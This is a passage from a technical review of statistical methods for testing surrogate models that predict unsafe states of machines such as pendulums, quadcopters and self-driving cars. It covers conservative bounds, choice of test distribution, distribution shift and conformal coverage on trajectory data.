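The comparison with random states is strong evidence that it matters where the extra labels go. All 50 runs on each problem shared one initial surrogate, and Gao and Karniadakis divided its oracle calls among them, which makes the saving look larger than it would be for a single run. For the three larger problems, that surrogate needed 512 calls, so a single run would take about 720. That is roughly a sixth of the calls needed without a surrogate, compared with a nineteenth when the initial calls are divided among the runs. Sharing the surrogate also means that the spread between runs leaves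 out any variation from the initial training set.

On the diffusion problem, an older method based on a Gaussian process met its stopping rule after the first 220 calls and estimated the failure probability as exactly zero. The surrogate's confidence was high everywhere, even though it had missed the whole failure region.

The new method's final estimate also relies on the surrogate's labels, so it could be wrong in the same way without any warning. Labeling the final sample with the oracle would remove this bias if q is fixed and covers the failure region.

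### Shifting a surrogate to be conservative

A safety engineer may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is equally likely to be too low. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews a method for this that subtracts a constant from the surrogate's predicted safety margin. The constant is the largest amount by which the surrogate overestimated the margin on n fresh test states. (The published formula has this subtraction the wrong way round.)

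The underlying theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the shifted surrogate still overestimates the margin on at most a fraction (6/n)ln(n/α) of new states, where n is the number of test states. Bousquet concludes that about 512 test states are enough to bound the failure probability by 0.1, with roughly a 0.1 chance that the bound is wrong. About 8,280 are enough to bound it by 0.01, with roughly a 0.01 chance of error.

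This conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation allows the surrogate to overestimate the margin on a fraction of states equal to the failure probability itself, and those could be exactly the states that fail. A valid upper bound has to add this permitted fraction to the shifted surrogate's failure probability. To keep the fraction to 0.1% with 99% confidence, the theorem would require nearly 100,000 test states. But the shift is the largest of n observed differences, so the scenario bound from the previous section also applies, and it requires only 4,603 test states.

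Bousquet's experiments show that the method can be unreliable in practice. Bousquet used small neural networks with two to five inputs and learned the shift along with the surrogate.

| True failure probability | Inputs | Average "upper bound" | Share of bounds that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.112 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.138 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.031 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0028 | 18% |
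| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0062 | 34% |

In the last row, the average bound was six times too high, but a third of the bounds were still too low. The same shift was large enough for some networks but too small for others.

Known properties of the oracle can give firmer bounds. One such property is monotonicity, meaning that the safety margin always rises or always falls as each input increases. A failure then proves that all more extreme states also fail, and a safe state proves that all less extreme ones are safe. Bousquet reports a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a true probability of 10⁻⁴ after 200 oracle calls on a three-input problem, with no surrogate. With five inputs and 250 calls, the bound rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴. Few oracles are known to be monotonic.

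The three approaches differ in what they assume and in how rare a failure they can handle.

| Work | Failure probabilities tested | Inputs | Oracle calls in one run | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renganathan and Booth | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.02 | 2 to 5 | about 75 to a few hundred | a smooth oracle that a Gaussian process can fit |
| Gao and Karniadakis | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 2 to 100 | about 220 to 720 | a surrogate that is accurate near the boundary, and a q that reaches every failure region |
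| Bousquet, shifted networks | 0.001 to 0.1 | 2 to 5 | 100 to 250 for training | a shift that also holds on new states |

None of these results is a measured miss rate. An estimated failure probability can be correct, or even too high, when the surrogate misses many positive states, because false alarms can offset the misses. To measure misses, a tester can use the same sampling methods but count only states that the oracle labels positive and the surrogate classifies as negative. The oracle must label the test states, and none of them can have been used to train the surrogate.

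### Measuring misses and searching for them

A search for misses, such as the genetic algorithm that Phan and colleagues used for retraining, can prove with one confirmed miss that the surrogate is imperfect, but it can't measure how often the surrogate misses. The number of misses found depends on how long the search runs and which states it explores. Importance weights can't correct for this, because the probability that the search reaches a given state is unknown. A hundred misses found this way might all lie in one tiny region or be spread over 1% of the state space.

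A tester can still use a search to decide where to sample. Suppose the search finds several misses in a box that fills 0.01% of the state space. The tester can treat the box as its own stratum and label 1,000 fresh uniform draws from it. If 300 of them are misses, the box contributes about 0.003% to the overall miss rate, with a relative standard error of about 5%. The misses from the search don't count towards the 300, because they determined where the box was. The rest of the state space still needs its own random sample, even if the search found nothing there.

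## When is a uniform distribution the wrong one to test on?

The sampling methods above estimate a surrogate's error under a chosen target distribution, which was uniform in most of the examples. A uniform distribution is a sensible default when nobody knows which states the surrogate will be used on. It can mislead when the machine visits only a small part of the state space, or when the error estimate depends on how the designer defined the variables and their limits. Inputs such as road scenes have no natural uniform distribution.

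### Uniform states or expected use

Cairoli and colleagues leave the choice to the application, and there are good arguments for both options.

Engineers can run a uniform test without forecasting how people will use the machine. Each region counts in proportion to its volume, even if the machine has rarely been there. The result also remains valid if an engineer later changes how the machine is operated, as long as the labels stay the same. Phan and colleagues gave another reason in 2018: a random disturbance may restart a system in a state outside its usual starting region, and someone may then need to know whether it is safe. This is a good reason to test beyond normal operation, but not to choose a uniform distribution in particular. A gust of wind changes a drone's velocity much more than its altitude, so the states it produces cluster around the usual ones.

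The main argument for testing on expected use is that only the error rate on the states the machine visits predicts how often the monitor will be wrong in practice. If the monitor answers 360,000 queries an hour, the expected number of wrong answers per hour is 360,000 times that rate. The error rate on uniformly sampled states can be very different. Suppose the machine stays within a region that fills a share v of the state space and visits all parts of it equally. Its error rate there can be anything from zero to the uniform error rate divided by v. If the uniform error rate is 0.2% and the region fills 1% of the space, the upper limit is 20%.

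Even if a machine starts in a uniformly random state, its state soon stops being uniformly distributed. Under the pendulum's usual control law, θ′ = ω and ω′ = −2ω − θ, any patch of states shrinks in area by a factor of e^(−2t). The patch has 14% of its original area after one time unit and about 1/22,000 after five. A uniform test therefore matches queries much better just after a large random disturbance than a few moments later.

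Phan and colleagues suggested that dynamics-aware sampling may be the most appropriate for monitoring a running system, although their results on visited states were sometimes better and sometimes worse than on uniform ones. It is also hard to predict which states a machine will visit in use, and a monitor that can override the controller changes them. A tester with a fast oracle can test on both uniform and visited states and report the two error rates separately, since they measure error over different distributions.

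### Coordinates and limits

"Uniform" has no meaning until someone has chosen the variables. Suppose a surrogate for a car is wrong at every speed above 24 metres per second and right at every lower speed, and the permitted range is 0 to 30. If the tester draws speeds uniformly, the error rate is 6/30, or 20%. If the tester describes the same states by their kinetic energy and draws that uniformly, the error rate is

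1 − (24/30)² = 36%.

Both figures are correct. Energy grows with the square of speed, so equal steps in energy put more of the test states at high speeds. In general, drawing y = g(x) uniformly is the same as drawing x with a density proportional to |g′(x)|. Squares, logarithms and reciprocals therefore change the distribution, while a change of units, such as from metres per second to kilometres per hour, has a constant g′ and leaves it uniform.

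The results also depend on the limits of the sampled range. If speeds ran from 0 to 40 metres per second and the surrogate were wrong at every speed above 24, the error rate would be 40% for uniform speed and 64% for uniform energy. The pendulum's box allows angular velocities up to 1.5 in either direction, and its positive wedges fill about 12.3% of it. With a limit of 1, the formula for the pendulum's motion gives 6.7%, so the share of positive states falls by almost half even though the pendulum is the same. The quadcopter's high share of positive states, 72%, likewise depends on a box that combines altitudes of 50 to 100 with vertical speeds of up to 150 in either direction.

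When a system has several modes, a state consists of a mode and some continuous variables, and more than one way of sampling these states could be called uniform. When the modes together cover the whole continuous range, Phan and colleagues first draw the continuous variables uniformly and then pick a mode that permits them. Otherwise they draw the mode first. If mode A permits values from 0 to 100 and mode B only values from 0 to 20, drawing the value first and then picking at random between the permitted modes puts 10% of the states in mode B. Drawing the mode first puts half of them there, and weighting each mode by the length of its range puts 17% there.

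Physical limits sometimes determine the range to sample. An angle has a natural range, and a motor has a top speed. In other cases, the tester has to guess which values will occur in use. When Phan and colleagues trained a surrogate to handle different versions of the neuron model, they drew each constant uniformly from within 50% of its default value. This range is reasonable to try, but using it amounts to assuming that all such versions are equally likely and that no others will occur. A tester who reports an error rate on uniform samples should therefore also report which variables were sampled and their limits.

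### Many variables

The limits matter more as the number of variables grows. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, but a ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25% of it. Nearly all uniformly sampled states in that cube therefore lie towards the corners. The last column below gives the share of uniformly sampled states in which every variable is within the middle 80% of its range.

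| Variables | Share of the cube inside the ball | Share with no variable near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 64% |
| 3 | 52% | 51% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 11% |
| 29 | about 10⁻¹¹% | 0.15% |

For the seven-variable quadcopter, about four in five uniformly sampled states have at least one variable close to a limit. For a system with as many variables as the 2018 helicopter model, almost every sampled state has at least one variable close to a limit, and most have several.

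Uniform sampling can produce combinations that may never occur in a real machine, such as extreme tilt, spin and speed all at once. These states could make a surrogate look better than it is if they are obviously positive and easy to classify, or worse if the surrogate has never needed to be accurate there. Setting wider limits as a precaution makes this problem more severe. If an engineer doubles the range of each of ten variables, the original box takes up only 1/1,024 of the new one.

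A uniform test may contain no states from normal operation. If a machine has seven variables and normally keeps each within a tenth of its range, its usual states fill one ten-millionth of the sampled space. A test of 10,000 uniformly sampled states would have only a 0.1% chance of including one of them. The surrogate could be wrong throughout normal operation, raising constant false alarms, and still get an excellent score.

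### Errors at the border

A low average error can also hide a small region where the surrogate is unreliable. Phan and colleagues did the 20 × 20 grid analysis in the 2017 study because they wanted to know in which states an operator could safely query the surrogate of a running system. They tested both the pendulum and the neuron on 10,000 uniformly sampled states in each cell, or 4 million per system.

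The neuron's problem cells, like the pendulum's, lay along the border between positive and negative states. The published confidence intervals imply an error rate of about 2.6% in the pendulum's worst cell and 3.6% in the neuron's. The pendulum network's error on the ordinary uniform test was 0.01%. The two pendulum figures are compatible because a cell with an error rate of 2.6% adds only 0.0065 percentage points to the average over 400 cells. An ordinary test of 10,000 states would put about 25 of them in that cell, and there is roughly an even chance that the network would classify all 25 correctly.

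According to the 2017 paper, all or nearly all of the mistakes in those worst cells were false alarms. But that paper and its successor differ on which mistakes were misses, so the mistakes in the worst cells may instead have been misses, making up 2.6% or 3.6% of all states.

The border may matter more in use than its small volume suggests. A machine that becomes unsafe crosses it from negative states to positive ones. Unless a disturbance suddenly carries the machine far past the border, its first positive states will be close to it, where the surrogate is most likely to miss them. A miss there only delays the alarm briefly if the surrogate gets the next few states right, but the alarm may come too late if the misses continue along the trajectory. An average error over separate states can't distinguish these cases, whether the states are sampled uniformly or are typical of use.

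Phan and colleagues suggest that a tester who has found the weak cells could retrain the surrogate there, adjust the alarm threshold or replace the surrogate with a certified reachability checker. Weak cells are hard to find when there are many variables. A grid with 20 divisions per variable would have 400 cells for the pendulum but 1.28 billion for the quadcopter.

### Small volume, large distance

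A surrogate with a tiny error rate can still make mistakes far from the true border, particularly when there are many variables. A cube-shaped pocket that fills 0.01% of a two-variable box is 1% as wide as the box. With six variables, a pocket of the same volume is 22% as wide, and with ten it is 40% as wide. A surrogate could miss the whole pocket and still have an overall miss rate of 0.01%.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study this gap between probability and distance for reachable-set recovery, which is a different problem from testing a surrogate's labels. They draw starting states from a known set, run the system for a time T, and use the endpoints to estimate the set of all states reachable at time T. Many existing methods guarantee that the estimate misses little probability. Liu and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee,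 that the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimate is at most r. This means that no point of either set is further than r from the other set.

They prove that this takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Let L limit how sharply the system's rates of change differ between nearby states, so that two trajectories can separate by a factor of at most e^(LT). If the number of independent endpoint samples is below

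(e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ rⁿ)) × ln(1/(2δ)),

then for every estimation method there is some system and starting set for which the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The theorem covers sets without thin spikes. Every point of the starting set must lie in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, where R is at least 4r₀ and r is at most 2^(−(n+1)/n)e^(LT)r₀.

Take six variables, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05. If the trajectories don't spread apart at all, so that LT = 0, the bound is

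(10⁶/2⁷) × ln 10 ≈ 18,000 samples.

If LT = 1, it is e⁶ (about 403) times as large, or 7.3 million. By contrast, 4,603 samples without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, whatever the number of variables.

With fewer than 18,000 samples, some case must go wrong, but even 18,000 may be far too few in practice. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound, a number of samples that is enough to put every reachable point within r of the estimate. For uniform starting states in the same example, with LT = 0, this bound is about 120 billion. They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of the dependence on r, R and T. But the bounds also contain different powers of 2ⁿ, and with six variables they differ by a factor of almost seven million.

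The second bound gives a reason to sample uniformly, because it is inversely proportional to the lowest sampling density anywhere in the starting set, and a uniform distribution makes that density as high as possible. Uniform draws are a good choice among independent sampling schemes if the goal is to explore every region rather than to estimate an average under expected use.

Liu and colleagues also estimated reachable sets for simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. They compared uniform draws with a method that adjusts the starting states to look for informative endpoints. The slopes they report imply that halving the error would multiply the number of samples by these factors:

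| Variables | Uniform draws | Targeted draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

They conclude that targeting improves the constants but not the scaling. In the table, targeting appears to improve the rate as well, at least over the range tested, although both methods became much slower as the number of variables grew. The lower bound doesn't settle whether targeting improves the rate, because it applies only to independent samples, and targeted samples depend on earlier results. The theory also doesn't cover systems in which an operator can choose the controls freely during the run.

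A bound on a surrogate's overall miss rate doesn't show how large the region it misses is or where that region lies. To rule out large pockets of misses, an engineer needs more than an average, such as a proof for the whole region or a known limit on how quickly the oracle's safety margin can change.

### When use differs from the test

The statistical guarantees described earlier apply to new states drawn from the same distribution as the test or calibration states. A monitor certified on uniformly sampled states has no such guarantee on the states a particular machine visits. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what the tester knows about how the two distributions differ.

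One approach is to assume a limit on how much the distribution of the real system's trajectories differs from the simulator's. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh train a surrogate on simulator runs to predict a system's trajectory, then calculate how much to widen its predictions to also cover a real system that behaves somewhat differently. In their experiments, they measure the difference by total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions.

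If the total variation is at most τ, a tester who wants an error rate of at most ε in use has to calibrate for an error rate of about ε − τ. With ε = 5% and τ = 2%, the tester has to calibrate for 3%, which takes at least 33 runs instead of about 20. With τ = 4.9%, the tester needs about 1,000 runs. If τ is as large as ε, no guarantee is possible, because all the probability that has moved may have gone to cases where the prediction is wrong.

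Total variation can give a very loose bound on a surrogate's error. In the earlier pendulum example, 12.5% of uniform states were positive but only 0.1% of those in the hypothetical log of normal operation, so the total variation between the two distributions is at least 12.4%. A tester who knew only this distance could not guarantee an error rate below 12.4% in normal operation. The density ratio gives a much tighter bound. If only the class mix differs, the ratio is at most 1.14, so the low-alarm surrogate, whose uniform error is 0.34%, has an error of at most 0.39% on the log.

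Hashemi and colleagues reduce the pessimism by considering only the shift in the surrogate's prediction errors, which can't be larger than the shift in the trajectories. But the method still requires a value for τ, which they acknowledge is usually unknown in practice. They say it can be estimated from data. In their experiments, they altered the simulator to stand in for the real system and used 300,000 trajectories to estimate the shift. Anyone with that many trajectories from a real machine could test the surrogate on them directly. The method is more useful when engineers can defend a value of τ on other grounds, such as known manufacturing tolerances.

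A sudden rise in the number of predictions rejected as doubtful may also warn an operator that conditions have changed while the machine is running. In 2021, Cairoli and colleagues increased the measurement noise in their simulated systems without retraining the surrogates. On a model of three water tanks, accuracy fell and the rejection rule rejected more predictions. They call these results preliminary. The rule also detected a smaller share of the mistakes, so the predictions it accepted became less reliable even as it rejected more.

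### States along one trajectory

The states of a running machine also depend on one another. In the comparison of independent and sequential data from the first section, Cairoli and colleagues trained and tested surrogates on overlapping sections of long trajectories, 100 from each run. Accuracy was mostly lower than with independent states. For surrogates that first estimate the system's state, accuracy fell from 98.42% to 91.47% on the pendulum and from 98.93% to 95.74% on the water tanks, but only from 99.84% to 99.64% on the helicopter.

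This doesn't show how much harder the visited states were, because the surrogates were also trained on different data, 5,000 runs instead of 50,000 independent sequences. Cairoli and colleagues suggest that the correlated samples may have covered the state space poorly, and that a different kind of network might suit sequences better.

They also checked whether conformal prediction sets still contained the correct label 95% of the time. Coverage ranged from 93.4% to 95.9%, and they concluded that the guarantee held in practice although the theory behind it no longer applied. Whether 93.4% is close enough to 95% depends on how independent the data are. The test set had 100,000 sections and the calibration set 85,000, but these came from only 1,000 and 850 runs. If all the sections were independent, the shortfall would be about 15 standard errors. If all the sections of a run tended to be right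 or wrong together, it would be about 1.5, which chance could easily explain.

For intermediate cases, a standard approximation for the number of independent sections is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of sections per run and c is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and c = 0.5, 100,000 test sections give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignores this would be about seven times too narrow.

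*Predictive inference for time series* (2025) examines why split conformal prediction works so well on dependent data. Earlier theory limited the loss of coverage to roughly the square root of t/n, where n is the number of observations and t is the time the process takes to forget its past. In the paper's experiment, the loss appeared to shrink in proportion to t/n. Ignoring constants, if t = 100 and n = 10,000, the earlier limit would allow a loss of up to 10 percentage points, while the rate seen in the experiment would give a loss of 1 point.

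*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) examines how far the coverage observed in a single test can stray from its expected value, which a tester needs to know to interpret a figure like 93.4%. For many dependent processes, the observed coverage is approximately normally distributed, with a spread that reflects the dependence. When the dependence lasts very long, the distribution may not be normal, and the usual confidence interval formula fails.

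Cairoli and colleagues were more cautious in their 2023 tutorial, writing that conformal prediction needs adapting to recover its guarantee on sequences. The simplest adaptation is to treat a whole run as one observation, because runs with independently drawn starting states are independent of one another even though the states within each run are not. Hashemi and colleagues do this, as do Ma, Kantaros and colleagues in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). Both score each run by its largest weighted prediction error, so one threshold applies to the whole run.

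The alternative is to set a separate limit for each prediction and add up the chances of error, which takes many more calibration runs. One system that Hashemi and colleagues tested has two variables and runs for 50 steps, so each run involves 100 predictions. To hold the total chance of error to 5%, each prediction can have only a 0.05% chance, and calibrating at that level takes at least 1,999 runs, compared with 19 for a single score per run.

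For a surrogate that gives yes-or-no answers, a tester can apply the same idea by counting a run as a failure if the surrogate misses any positive state in it. If none of 459 independent runs fails, the tester can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would fail. A failure rate per run is probably closer to what an operator wants to know than an error rate per state. Ma and colleagues allow the distribution of starting states to be unknown, but the guarantee still covers only starts from that distribution, so a new operator who starts the machine differently would need a new test.

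### Road scenes

Some inputs have no natural uniform distribution. A camera image with every pixel drawn uniformly at random would look like static, and a test made of such images would almost certainly not include a road. A designer could instead describe road scenes by parameters, such as the number of cars, the time of day and the amount of rain, and draw each one uniformly. The result would then depend on which parameters the designer chose and how they were measured, such as whether rain was measured by its rate or by how far a driver can see.

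Testers of self-driving cars usually try to test on the distribution of conditions they expect in use. Luo and colleagues define their target distribution this way, and it can be restricted to one part of the domain, such as city driving at night. Their scenes include the shape of the road and the positions and intentions of other road users. They measure results such as the shortest time to collision. To get realistic scenes, they use log replay, in which a simulator reconstructs situations that real vehicles recorded and runs the current driving software in them.

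Sampling test states from logs avoids the arbitrary choice of a uniform distribution, but it assumes that future states will resemble the logged ones. The control-variate method of Luo and colleagues assumes that its real and simulated scenes all come from the target distribution. If the extra simulated scenes come from quieter roads, the estimate is biased by β times the difference between the simulator's average result on those roads and on the target roads, where β is the weight on the simulator's results. Adding more scenes from the quiet roads wouldn't reduce this bias.

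Reporting results by category makes this assumption easier to change. Suppose a surrogate that predicts collisions has an error rate of 2% in cities at night and 0.2% elsewhere. If 5% of driving is in cities at night, the overall error rate is 0.29%. For a taxi service that does 30% of its driving there, it is 0.74%. The tester can calculate the second figure without new labels if the scenes within each category are similar for the taxi service and for driving overall.

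Reweighting can't supply an error rate for a category that the logs don't contain, such as flooded underpasses if no recorded vehicle ever met one. Someone would have to stage or simulate such scenes, and would still have to guess their share of future driving.
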